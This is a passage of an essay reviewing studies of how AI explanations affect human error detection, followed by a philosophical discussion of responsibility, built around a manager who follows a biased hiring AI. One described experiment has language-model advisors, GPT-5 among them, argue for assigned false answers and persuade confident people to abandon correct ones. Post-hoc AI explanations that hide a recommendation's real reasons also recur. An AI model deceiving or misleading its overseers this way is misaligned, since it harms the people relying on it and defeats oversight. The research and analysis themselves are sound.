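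The ranked list was meant to resemble good medical practice, in which doctors consider several diagnoses before settling on one, but the radiologists followed four out of five of its wrong first choices. The researchers suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages doctors from considering other diagnoses. The content of the lists may also have mattered. In the published example, the list presented its first diagnosis as the best fit and gave reasons why each of the others was less likely, so a doctor would have seen the alternatives mostly as diagnoses to dismiss.

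All these figures rest on a few AI mistakes: four with step-by-step reasons, five with the brief answer and seven with the list. The mistakes were not always in the same cases, and the extra ones in the lists may have been unusually tempting. Even so, long experience clearly didn't protect the radiologists from every kind of explanation. Khanna and colleagues' exploratory result for competent but unsure medical students suggests the same. A badly designed explanation can take away much of an expert's own ability to detect errors.

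### Thinking before accepting

Cognitive forcing is meant to make people use the ability they already have. In its simplest version, they decide before seeing the advice. In both of Xu and colleagues' experiments, half of the participants made a diagnosis and then saw the AI's, while the other half saw the AI's advice first and later reconsidered without it. Final accuracy was about the same in either order, for both laypeople and physicians.

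The researchers still recommend that doctors decide first, because seeing the AI first seemed to make people more deferential. Among laypeople, the share of deferential participants was 8.4 points higher on average when they saw the AI first, but this difference could be due to chance. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, for those who read written reasons. But the 153 physicians were divided among eight groups, so 19 points is only three or four people. The measure used also doesn't distinguish deference from ignorance. Columbia DBMI presents timing as the weak point in the physicians' resistance to errors, but these numbers can't support so strong a claim.

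In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing with photographs of meals. The analysis covered 199 people, who had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in each meal with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested a swap and explained it by estimating the reduction in carbohydrates and the similarity in flavour. It was right for 75% of the meals. For the rest, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing another ingredient.

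Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a note when the AI was uncertain. Others faced one of three kinds of cognitive forcing, which required them to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it.

| | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
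| Chose the right ingredient to remove, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's choice, AI wrong | | 64% | 48% |

Forcing raised correct choices on the AI's mistakes from 8% to 27%, compared with 49% for people without any AI, so it recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost with the AI. No kind of forcing was clearly better than the others. The benefit was smaller for the whole swap, which also required choosing a good replacement. Forcing raised correct answers on that task from 3% to 9% and had no clear effect on how often people followed the AI's wrong suggestion.

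Overall accuracy hardly changed, so forcing must have lowered accuracy when the AI was right. The averages imply that in those cases people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time when the explanation was shown at once, and about 67% with forcing. On these figures, forcing made people less willing to accept advice in general (c rises from about −0.47 to −0.20), but also better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones (d′ rises from about 0.22 to 0.49). This is the best evidence that any of the four remedies improves discrimination, though discrimination is still low with forcing.

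Whether forcing is worthwhile depends on the AI's accuracy. If it lowers the share of correct choices by 5 points when the AI is right and raises it by 19 points when the AI is wrong, it increases the total number of correct choices only while the AI is right less than about 79% of the time. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, forcing would lose nearly five correct choices in every hundred cases and gain about one.

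This experiment gives limited support to the common belief that users dislike cognitive forcing. On five-point scales, people trusted the AI slightly less with forcing (3.72 against 3.91) and were slightly less keen to use it often (3.62 against 3.78), but both differences could be due to chance. They did not find the task harder, and the only significant difference was that they thought the system was more complex. The ratings may still discourage companies from using forcing, because trust in the AI and eagerness to use it were associated with worse performance when the AI was wrong.

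Cognitive forcing also leaves the explanation one-sided. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! (2023)* points out that people who have to think first still get help only with the AI's recommendation and no useful information about the other options. A person who doubts the recommendation therefore has to work out the alternative alone, which may be why people in the meal experiment often rejected the AI's suggestion without finding the right swap.

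Forcing people to answer before they see the AI's answer can lead them to disregard good advice as well as bad. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software whose suggestions improved doctors' accuracy when they arrived early, but did little once the doctors had formed their own hypotheses. It is also unclear whether the benefit of forcing lasts. de Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, notes that researchers have mostly tested such strategies within single sessions. Over months of work, people could learn to type in any answer just to see the AI's.

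### Feedback on the AI's record

People could also learn from experience when to trust an AI. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, usually a language model, and could change their answer after each conversation. The researchers told the advisor which answer to defend, and it could make false statements to do so.

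The third experiment had 420 participants. In the first four conversations, the assistant defended the right answer every time for some people and the wrong answer every time for others. Half the participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. The fifth question was always one the participant had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the assistant always argued that they were wrong. Instead of having a conversation, some participants saw only a one-line hint naming an answer.

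| Share who gave up their right answer | Assistant previously right every time | Assistant previously wrong every time |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times out of four still persuaded nearly half of the participants to give up a correct answer. (The ten-point difference from the helpful assistant could be due to chance.) These participants had all committed to an answer in advance and were almost certain of it, so deciding first is evidently not much protection against an advisor that can argue back.

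Both assistants were wrong this time. With feedback, people followed the previously unreliable assistant much less often, but 67% followed the one that had been right, compared with 38% without feedback. Each group had between 39 and 61 people, so chance is an unlikely explanation for that difference. Feedback taught people how good the assistant's record was but did not help them judge the claim in front of them, and a good record made a false claim more convincing.

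The first experiment, with 123 participants, confirms this. All of them received feedback, and they were unsure about the fifth question. The assistant defended the truth to some and a falsehood to others. It persuaded 76% of people when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. People trusted reliable assistants more than unreliable ones, but could not tell true claims from false ones.

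Feedback can therefore help an organisation to stop using a bad system. It helps much less with overseeing a good one, and most AI systems that reach a hospital or a bank will resemble the helpful assistant. Each confirmed success gives the overseer another reason to accept the next recommendation, including the rare one that is wrong. Feedback could improve error detection if the AI failed in a recognisable kind of case, such as X-rays of elderly patients, because people could learn to check those cases more carefully. Jones and colleagues didn't test this. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, explanations raised acceptance even though participants received feedback on every case.

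People showed some ability to detect falsehoods on the early questions, which they had answered with high confidence. In the third experiment, the assistant changed the minds of people who received no feedback 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. One-line hints changed people's minds 25% of the time when true and 32% when false. These rates give a d′ of 0.93 for conversations and −0.21 for hints.

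This is evidence for the checking view. Unlike a bare answer, an argument gave people something to assess, and those who thought they knew the subject had a chance to notice that it was weak. But these results are exploratory, and the true and false claims came from different assistants, one always right and the other always wrong. In the second experiment, the advantage for the truth was present in the first conversation, before the assistant had any track record, but in the third it was small at first and grew.

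The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisors, who also had to defend whichever answer they were assigned. On the last question, human advisors succeeded 65% of the time when defending the truth and 33% when defending a falsehood, compared with 78% and 63% for GPT-5. The gap between defending truth and defending falsehood was not reliably different for humans and GPT-5, but GPT-5 was more persuasive overall and wrote messages about four times as long.

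In most workplaces, feedback will also be slower and less clear than it was here. Jones and colleagues point out that people usually ask an AI about things they don't know, and that the results of financial or career advice arrive late and have many causes. A hospital could at least have experts review a sample of its decisions.

### Arguments for the other answer

People who have heard only one argument tend to look for more support for it, which is the reason for showing them both sides. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Confirmation bias* as part of research on scalable oversight, the search for ways people can reliably supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

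In their first study, 192 people each answered four questions, each with two possible answers, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They answered each question on their own, then discussed it with the language model GPT-3.5. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. It answered three of the four questions correctly. Before the discussion, half the participants read two arguments by the model, one for each answer.

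The researchers had registered three predictions about these arguments, and the results supported none of them.

| Registered prediction about seeing both arguments | Result |
|---|---|
| A larger rise in the probability people give to the truth | No significant effect (p = 0.38) |
| A larger rise in accuracy | No significant effect (p = 0.43) |
| A larger gap between how far people move towards the model's right answers and its wrong ones | No significant effect (p = 0.48) |

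The last prediction comes closest to testing discrimination. The arguments did make people less willing to follow the model. Talking to the model multiplied the odds that people gave to its answer by about 5 without the arguments and by about 2.9 with them.

A further analysis, which the researchers had not preregistered, was more encouraging. When the model's answer was wrong, people who had seen both arguments were more accurate (p < .001), and the researchers found no matching loss on the other questions. Final accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them. If people did equally well on the questions the model got right, this four-point difference would mean a gain of about 16 points on the ones it got wrong, which would be a real improvement in telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

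This result calls for caution, partly because each person saw only one question that the model got wrong, so it depends on fewer than 200 answers. Some people may also have been right because they followed the AI. People answered 72 of those questions correctly, but in 20 of these cases the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants had noticed the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from its statements, which is much closer to error detection.

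People who saw both arguments were still no more accurate than the model, which was right 75% of the time. They were also less well calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities matched the truth less closely. Making people doubt a fairly accurate model helps only if they catch enough of its mistakes to make up for the correct answers they reject.

In Palod and colleagues' experiment with exam problems, two-sided arguments similarly lowered acceptance of both right and wrong answers compared with the model's full reasoning. The two experiments show that opposing arguments make people more cautious. It is still unclear whether they also help people tell right answers from wrong ones, but a larger registered study could settle this. The ranked lists given to radiologists suggest that alternatives need arguments in their favour, because merely mentioning them can make the first choice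 look stronger.

In their second study, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers time to look for evidence. Each freelancer answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they stated their own view, read GPT-4's answer and reasons, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without using AI. Half also received a list of questions to investigate, written by GPT-4.

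Although these conditions should have been ideal for checking, people were even more confident in the AI's answer after their research, including when it was wrong. They apparently treated each claim they could confirm as support for the conclusion. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, found that people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources. The results may differ because a source can settle a general-knowledge question more easily than a question of contract law.

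The AI's suggested questions did not help either. Accuracy was 73% with them and 74% without, and an exploratory analysis suggests that they did some harm. People who had the questions were less willing to accept the AI's correct answers but just as willing to accept its wrong ones. The questions in effect influenced which of the AI's claims people checked, and experts judged that only about 40% of the questions were likely to lead a layperson in a useful direction.

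Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answers, and they averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, but two others scored 50% and 58%. The group is too small to prove much, but the result suggests giving some cases to reviewers who have not seen the AI's answer. Recchia and colleagues warn that these reviewers' judgement may still not be independent, because people who know an AI well can often guess what it would say.

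## Whether felt understanding can meet the knowledge condition for responsibility

None of these remedies catches every error, so some people will accept wrong recommendations that they feel sure they understand. Whether they are to blame for any resulting harm depends partly on the knowledge condition, which concerns what they knew, believed or could have known when they decided.

*From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) discusses the example of Herbert, a human resources manager who fills a management job with help from an AI that assesses the applicants. The AI recommends rejecting April, a Black woman, because it is biased against applicants like her, and Herbert rejects her. He could have overruled the AI, and nobody forced or drugged him, so his responsibility depends on what he knew.

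### What Herbert would have to know

Baum and colleagues list four things a responsible person may have to be aware of, or be in a position to be aware of.

| What the condition may require | What this means for Herbert |
|---|---|
| What one is doing | He is discriminating against April as well as rejecting her |
| The likely consequences | A good candidate will lose the job because of her race and sex |
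| The moral significance of the act | This is unfair to her |
| The alternatives | He can overrule the AI or assess her application himself |

The top row needs care because one act can be described in several ways. In an example from the same paper, someone flips a switch to turn on a light and, by a freak accident, electrocutes a neighbour. She is responsible for turning on the light, but not for electrocuting the neighbour, because she could not have foreseen it. Herbert likewise knows that he is rejecting April, but he may have no way of knowing that he is discriminating against her.

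Philosophers disagree about whether the manager has to be aware of this to be responsible. For Baum and colleagues, it is enough that he was in a position to know, so a manager who had a clear explanation on his screen and didn't read it would qualify. Sterz and colleagues require a responsible overseer to have sufficient knowledge, which on a strict reading would exclude him. Most people would say that the careless manager should have known, meaning that others could reasonably expect him to find out, given his job, his training and the time he had. Being able to find out isn't enough, since he could have found out a great deal by spending a week on each application.

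Experiments on error detection are evidence of what others can reasonably expect a user to notice. If most conscientious managers miss the bias when given the same explanation, it is harsh to say that Herbert should have noticed it. Clinicians who saw heat maps over the wrong part of a chest X-ray had evidence of the fault, yet the heat maps did not clearly reduce the harm from the biased AI, so showing ordinary users a fact does not always put them in a position to know what it implies.

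### Explanations that give reasons

Baum and colleagues argue that Herbert often needs an explanation to be responsible for what he does to April. Without one, he can't know that he is discriminating against her, and he is not at fault for trusting the AI, because a reputable body has accredited it. If an explanation shows that the AI marked her down for her race and sex, he is in a position to know. If the AI instead used her college, hobbies and postcode, which together can reveal her race, an explanation that listed them could still make Herbert suspicious, and he could then check how the AI had rated similar applicants.

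Their other argument is about disagreement with the AI. Suppose Herbert had put April in his top three because of her grades, her experience abroad and her foreign language, but the AI left her out. The AI may be biased, or it may have found that people with these strengths soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so he doesn't know whether following the AI would wrong April or overruling it would harm his company, and whatever he decides will be arbitrary. If he had the AI's reasons, he could work out whether he and the AI disagree about a fact, such as how much experience April has, or about how much that fact should count.

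This is why they prefer reasons to counterfactuals. Suppose April's mother bribed a university to admit April, and the AI reports that it would have recommended April without the bribe. The AI may have treated the bribe as a sign of bad character, or only as grounds for ignoring her degree. Herbert might agree with only one of these reasons, but he can't tell from the counterfactual which one the AI used.

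The argument is convincing for true explanations. Baum and colleagues specify that a reason explanation should include only information that actually contributed to the recommendation, and they admit that even good explanations may not always make Herbert responsible. But many explanations people see are post-hoc and need not meet this standard. A language model asked to justify April's rejection might write that she has never managed a large team. Herbert can confirm this from her application, feel that he understands the recommendation, and still not know that her race decided it. He may be worse off than with no explanation, since without one he would at least know he was missing something.

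Sterz and colleagues require knowledge for both responsibility and effective oversight, but that knowledge need not be perfect. Overseers need to know enough about the system, its risks and the effects of stepping in to do their job, and some jobs require more than others. Effective oversight also requires the right intentions, so by their conditions a racist manager who knows exactly what the AI is doing is responsible but not effective.

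So if an explanation misleads a manager about the AI's bias, the manager fails as an overseer and, for the same reason, is not directly responsible for the result. A company might put Herbert in charge of the AI to prevent unfair decisions and to take the blame for any that get through. If the AI's explanations mislead him, he may not serve either purpose.

### The argument against the feeling

J. D. Trout's objection to relying on felt understanding was originally about science. *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (Trout 2002) argues that scientists and laypeople take the feeling as a sign that an explanation is good, even though it can accompany bad explanations and be absent from good ones. Trout attributes the feeling partly to overconfidence and partly to hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that one could have predicted it. His historical examples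 include alchemists and the ancient physician Galen, who blamed melancholy on black bile and presumably found this explanation very satisfying.

Trout did not discuss responsibility, but his objection can be extended to Herbert, who has read that April never managed a large team and feels that he understands why the AI rejected her.

1. Herbert is responsible for discriminating against April only if he knew, or was in a position to know, that he was doing so.
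2. The explanation gave him a feeling of understanding why the AI rejected her.
3. People have this feeling equally often after true and false explanations.
4. If a feeling is equally common in both cases, having it is no evidence that an explanation is true.
5. So the feeling did not put Herbert in a position to know why the AI rejected April.
6. So unless he had some other way of knowing, he is not responsible for discriminating against her.

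Step 4 follows from Bayes' rule, but Trout's examples can't establish step 3. They show that people can feel they understand a false theory, but step 3 requires that this happen as often as with a true one. The experiments don't establish step 3 either. Some people felt they understood a diet app after reading empty explanations, but in other studies people trusted an AI less when its explanations contradicted themselves or made little sense.

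Surprisingly, the argument also excuses Herbert. When something has gone wrong, meeting the knowledge condition makes overseers open to blame, though discussions of AI often treat it as a standard they should be proud to meet.

The argument applies only when the feeling of understanding reassures people. Suppose an explanation convinces Herbert that the AI rejected April because of her race, and he accepts the recommendation anyway. If AI explanations are usually unreliable and this one is true by luck, many philosophers would deny that he knows why the AI rejected her. But few people would excuse him on the grounds that his evidence was poor, since he correctly believed that race was the reason and still went ahead. When a true belief that one is doing wrong is enough for blame, a feeling of understanding can produce that belief, though it can't turn a false belief that nothing is wrong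 into knowledge.

### Understanding as a skill

De Regt (2004) replies directly to Trout in *Making sense of understanding*, defending a pragmatic kind of understanding that does help people gain knowledge. He develops the idea in *The epistemic value of understanding* (2009), where understanding depends on whether a theory is intelligible to the scientists who use it. His test for intelligibility, as Newman (2012) describes it in *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding*, is whether scientists can see roughly what follows from the theory without exact calculations. A similar test for Herbert would be whether he can tell roughly how the AI's assessment would change if April had gone to a different college.

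This is a defense of understanding, but not of the feeling of understanding. Herbert needs to be able to answer the question about the college, and he can do that without feeling that he understands. The feeling doesn't help him if he lacks the answer. Trout also accepts that people can genuinely understand something, but he thinks the feeling is a valid sign of understanding only if the explanation is accurate.

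They disagree more about truth. In *Scientific understanding* (2015), de Regt argues that a theory can give people understanding without being true, as long as they can use it to predict how something behaves. This is plausible for Herbert. He might picture the AI as an old-fashioned recruiter who prefers people like those the company already employs. The AI has no preferences, so the picture is false, but it would lead him to expect unfair rejections of applicants like April. That would be enough to make him wary, provided the picture is right about the cases that matter.

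Newman thinks de Regt asks for too much, because someone can follow an explanation of why planes stay in the air without being able to solve any problems in aerodynamics. He also criticises Trout's later proposal that genuine understanding requires a roughly true belief, relevant background knowledge and a reliable way of forming the belief. Newman objects that this describes knowledge rather than understanding, because a student could know the law that explains rainbows without seeing why rainbows follow from it.

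Responsibility seems to require less than understanding, even if Newman's objection is right about science. If an auditor tells Herbert that the AI rejected April because of her race, he knows enough to be blamed for accepting the recommendation, even if he doesn't know how the AI works and couldn't predict what it would recommend for anyone else.

### Abilities that an employer can test

Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, apply the idea of understanding as a skill to AI. They propose asking what a person can do rather than whether the person understands a system, and they sort these abilities into six groups: recognizing, assessing, predicting, intervening, explaining and designing. In their hiring example, a rejected applicant may want to know the reasons for one decision, the manager may need to know how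 the AI uses information about applicants, and a developer needs to know how the code works.

This would help an employer, who can test people's abilities before putting them in charge of an AI. It also clarifies what being in a position to know requires. Suppose Herbert can reliably pick out biased recommendations in a test when the explanations mention colleges and postcodes. If he sees the same details in April's case but doesn't think about them, he is still in a position to know. A manager who fails the test is probably not in that position, even if he feels he understands the AI well.

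An awkward consequence is that the manager who passes the test is open to more blame than the one who fails it, which gives managers a reason to avoid training. The obvious reply is that avoiding the training would itself be wrong. Stuart argues in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* that people have pragmatic understanding only if they are responsible for having the relevant skills, and that in science this means developing them in a way that deserves praise. If people can deserve praise for developing a skill, they can presumably also deserve blame for neglecting one that their job requires.

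### When the feeling is reliable

Grimm (2005), in *Understanding as an Epistemic Goal*, thinks Trout greatly exaggerates how unreliable the feeling of understanding is. Ptolemy was wrong to think that the sun went round the earth, but he was presumably right about many everyday things, such as why a fire wouldn't light when the wood was wet. Grimm also cites experiments in which children as young as two worked out which objects set off a machine that lit up and played music. In another experiment, adults tried to work out which of three imaginary aliens was reading the others' minds. They were good at this when they could only watch, and much better when they could change the aliens' thoughts.

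Grimm points out that these puzzles were new to everyone, so nobody brought false beliefs to them. In ordinary life, he argues, people can reliably see what depends on what only if their background beliefs are true, their evidence is good and varied, and they handle it carefully. In one of his examples, a woman watches 100 people take a cold remedy and recover within a week. She concludes that the remedy worked, without checking how quickly people recover if they take nothing.

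Herbert may fail on all three counts. He believes that an accredited AI is unbiased, he sees only the evidence that the explanation presents, and he doesn't compare April with similar applicants of other races. A tool for changing April's details and seeing how the AI responds might help, as it did with the aliens. But people in the loan experiment could invent applicants this way and still predicted the AI's output only slightly better than chance.

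A person who is right about a cause only by luck may also lack understanding. In another of Grimm's examples, a blacksmith usually heats his anvil until the chestnuts on it are about to explode, and times his hammer to touch each one at that moment. One day he leaves the anvil cold, and the blow itself shatters the chestnut. A visitor who thinks the hammer did it is right, but Grimm denies that she understands what happened, because she would have thought the same on all the other days, when the heat was the cause. If an AI's explanations usually leave out the real reasons, a manager who trusts a true one is in the same position.

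### What a feeling of conviction is worth

If the feeling is somewhat more common when the AI is right, step 3 of the argument against it is false, but the feeling may still be weak evidence. Suppose that 80 of every 100 recommendations are right, meaning that a fair review of the application would support them. Herbert feels convinced by 85% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a recommendation is right when he feels convinced is:

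(0.85 × 0.80) / (0.85 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.20) = 0.68 / 0.80 = 85%

| Of 100 recommendations | AI right | AI wrong | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert feels convinced | 68 | 12 | 85% |
| Herbert does not feel convinced | 12 | 8 | 60% |

Before reading any explanation, Herbert could already have been 80% sure that a recommendation was right. His conviction raises that probability by only five points. His doubts are more informative, because they lower it by 20 points. A company could therefore send the 20 cases he doubts to another reviewer, who might correct the eight mistakes among them, but the 12 mistakes that convinced him would still get through.

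Herbert's conviction would have to arise in no more than about 18% of wrong cases, instead of 60%, to make him 95% sure. He could also reach that level with a better AI. If the AI were right 95% of the time, his conviction would raise the probability that its answer was right to only 96.4%, so nearly all of his confidence would come from the AI's record.

Some of the evidence is less favorable than these invented rates. People judging exam problems were worse than Herbert at telling right answers from wrong ones, whatever explanation they saw. Experts can do better. If the radiologists who read step-by-step reasons accepted only the diagnoses that convinced them, their conviction would raise the probability that a diagnosis was correct from 80% to about 92%. But radiologists who saw only a brief answer did almost as well, so their conviction was probably informative because they knew radiology.

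An average can also hide the cases that matter most. Suppose the AI were right about only half of the Black women it recommended rejecting, and Herbert felt convinced at the same rates as before. Given his conviction, the chance that the AI was right about April would be only 59%, though he would probably feel as sure about her as about anyone else.

### Knowing where the AI goes wrong

Herbert might not need to understand the AI if he knew how often it made mistakes and with whom. Suppose it has recommended rejecting 1,000 applicants, and an audit finds that 40 of these recommendations were wrong. If Herbert knows only this overall figure, he will put the chance of a mistake in April's case at 4%, and he may reasonably move on. But suppose the audit also reveals that 50 of the 1,000 applicants were Black women, and that 20 of the 40 mistakes concerned them. The chance of a mistake is 40%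 for Black women like April and about 2% for everyone else.

A manager with the detailed figures doesn't know why the AI makes these mistakes, or whether it has made one about April. But he knows that accepting the recommendation without checking it seriously risks wronging her, and that knowledge is enough to make him reckless if he does so. Similarly, a driver who knows that his brakes often fail is to blame for driving, even if he doesn't know how brakes work.

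Baum and colleagues accept that a manager can sometimes settle a disagreement with the AI by comparing its record with his own. They object that the two records may be equally good, and that a record is often hard to establish in hiring. They add that developers often lack data on characteristics such as sexual orientation, and that overall figures can hide a bias. Even a well-tested system can fail when an application combines features in an unusual way. An explanation that mentions a strange factor may then be the only warning the manager gets.

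These are good reasons to provide explanations when detailed error rates don't exist, but they don't show that understanding is necessary for responsibility. If a company has these rates, they are a better basis for Herbert's decision than his sense of having understood, because they don't depend on how persuasive the explanation is.

### Blame for being misled

If Herbert didn't know about the bias, he may still be to blame for not knowing. Holly Smith examined cases like this in *Culpable Ignorance* (1983). In one of her examples, a doctor gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyesight. He doesn't know this is dangerous, but he would have known if he had read the latest issue of his medical journal. Smith separates the earlier failure that left him ignorant from the harmful act that followed. He can clearly be blamed for not reading the journal, but it is less clear whether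 he is also to blame for the injury.

The same problem arises for Herbert if he skipped his company's training on biased AI. Another manager might skip the same training and never receive a biased recommendation. The two were equally careless, so if Herbert deserves more blame, it is because of bad luck.

Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen have argued that blame for ignorance is rarer than people think. In their view, someone who does wrong in ignorance is to blame only if they are to blame for the ignorance, which requires an earlier failure, such as skipping training. If they didn't realise that skipping it was wrong, they are to blame for skipping it only if they are to blame for that ignorance too, which requires a still earlier failure. The regress ends only with an act they knew at the time was wrong. Rosen concludes that we can seldom be confident that anyone is to blame for anything,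 because we can seldom be confident that such an act occurred.

Felt understanding makes it harder to find a moment when someone knowingly did wrong. People who know that they don't understand an AI have a reason to look for help, and if they ignore it, they may be knowingly doing wrong. Those who feel that they understand have no such doubts. Herbert may have skipped the training and failed to check April's application because he thought he already understood the AI. On Rosen and Zimmerman's view, his excuse gets better the more completely an explanation reassures him.

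Many people will take this as a reason to reject the view. William FitzPatrick, for example, argues that people can be to blame for ignorance that results from vices such as laziness or arrogance, if others could reasonably have expected them to avoid it. This holds even if they never thought they were doing wrong. Grimm names similar faults to explain why people's sense of what depends on what can be wrong. On Baum and colleagues' view, a manager who was in a position to know about the bias can be directly to blame without any earlier failure, which also stops the regress early.

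Philosophers use the term *tracing* for justifying blame for a later act by pointing to an earlier one. Whether tracing justifies blaming Herbert depends on what he knew and how he came to be misled.

| What Herbert knew when he rejected April | Is he to blame for discriminating against her? |
|---|---|
| The explanation named her race, and he read it | Yes, because he knew what he was doing |
| It named her college and postcode, and he knew what these could reveal, but he didn't stop to think | Yes, if it is enough that he was in a position to know. Otherwise, only if the blame traces back to an earlier choice |
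| It mentioned only her lack of experience, and he had no reason to distrust it | No |
| It mentioned only her lack of experience, but his employer had warned him that explanations often left out the real reasons, and he had time to check | Probably, because he knowingly took a risk |
| He had the same warning, but his employer allowed him 30 seconds for each application | Less so, and his employer is more to blame |

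Herbert's feeling that he understands the AI may be just as strong in the third row as in the fourth. He is more to blame in the fourth because he had a reason not to rely on that feeling.

It may be hard to find an earlier choice to rely on the feeling of understanding, because people seldom decide to treat a feeling as proof. More often they get into the habit, and Manuel Vargas argues in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005) that people often can't foresee the harm their habits will do. New users of an AI have a particularly good excuse, because the illusion of explanatory depth affects most people and they can't detect it just by thinking harder.

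Herbert's excuse gets weaker once a test or feedback has shown him that he tends to be convinced by wrong recommendations. If he carries on as before, he is choosing to rely on a feeling he knows is unreliable, and he can foresee that someone may suffer. So an employer who tests overseers and gives them the results changes what they can fairly be blamed for, as well as how well they do the job.

Sterz and colleagues note that it is rational for people to turn their attention elsewhere when a system works reliably, and that a long period without mishaps can lead to "learned carelessness". They suggest that this may be a failure of self-control or a sign that the overseer's intentions no longer fit the role. But if the work is so dull that no normal person could stay attentive, the overseer lacks the self-control that responsibility requires, and whoever designed the job may be to blame.

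### Feeling responsible and being responsible

Explanations can also change people's sense of responsibility. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, June 2026) reports an online experiment in which 200 people classified prices with advice from an AI. Some also saw which features of the item had influenced each recommendation. The researchers looked at switches both from a right answer to the AI's wrong one and from a wrong answer to the AI's right one.

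The explanations made the AI seem more transparent, and this perceived transparency was directly associated with fewer switches to wrong answers. But they also led people to trust the AI's competence more and attribute more of the responsibility to it, and these changes were associated with more switches to wrong answers. The researchers found no comparable effects on switches to right answers. These results support both the checking view and the persuasion view, since the same explanation seems to have prompted some scrutiny while also making the AI look more trustworthy.

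The role of responsibility is less certain than the effect of the explanations. The researchers randomly assigned who saw explanations. They measured how much responsibility people gave the AI but did not vary it. People may have switched because they held the AI responsible, or held it responsible because they had followed it.

Even if the first interpretation is right, the experiment can't show who was responsible. It measured what people thought, and people can be wrong about their own responsibility, like a driver who blames the satnav for taking him the wrong way down a one-way street. People who saw the explanations could still reject the AI's recommendations. If the explanations gave them useful information, they may even have been more responsible while feeling less so. The feeling still matters in practice, because people who think the AI is responsible have less reason to check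 its work.

In other cases, the feeling is more accurate. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and an AI left six, four, two or one of them available, depending on the group. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever people did. People with only one option felt less responsible than everyone else, and felt that they had known less and done less to cause the crash. People with two options felt about as responsible as people with six.

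The drone overseers with a single option had good reason to feel this way, because they could only approve the AI's choice or refuse to act. The people classifying prices did not, since they were as free to disagree with the AI as people who saw no explanations. Both groups might give the same answer on a questionnaire, but only the drone overseers had lost some of the control that responsibility requires. Faas and colleagues also note that most philosophical theories don't count AI systems as moral agents, so any responsibility people assign to the AI may end up with nobody.

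### What Herbert owes April

If Herbert is not to blame, April may find that nobody is. Baum and colleagues think this is bad because managers who can't be blamed have less incentive to take care, and because it seems unjust that April, like the victim of a natural disaster, should have no one to be angry with. The developers may not be to blame either, since they may have tested the AI properly and been unable to foresee this mistake. Because many people were involved, it is also hard to establish who could have prevented it.

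Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, replies that in such cases there are too many responsible people rather than too few. He is concerned with answerability, not blame. In his view, people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong and could not have foreseen it. His main example, taken from Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver is not to blame, but it would be callous of him to tell the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what happened, and perhaps an apology.

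By this standard, Herbert is answerable to April regardless of what he knew, because he rejected her and his job obliged him to guard against discrimination. Kiener acknowledges that most philosophers don't recognise this as a genuine form of responsibility. It also wouldn't give April everything Baum and colleagues want for her, since she could demand an answer from Herbert but could not justly resent him.

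Felt understanding causes trouble even here. If April asks why she didn't get the job, Herbert will probably tell her that she has never managed a large team. He will be sincere, and what he says about her experience will be true, but it will give her a false idea of why the AI recommended rejecting her. To answer her honestly, he would have to realise that he doesn't know why it did.
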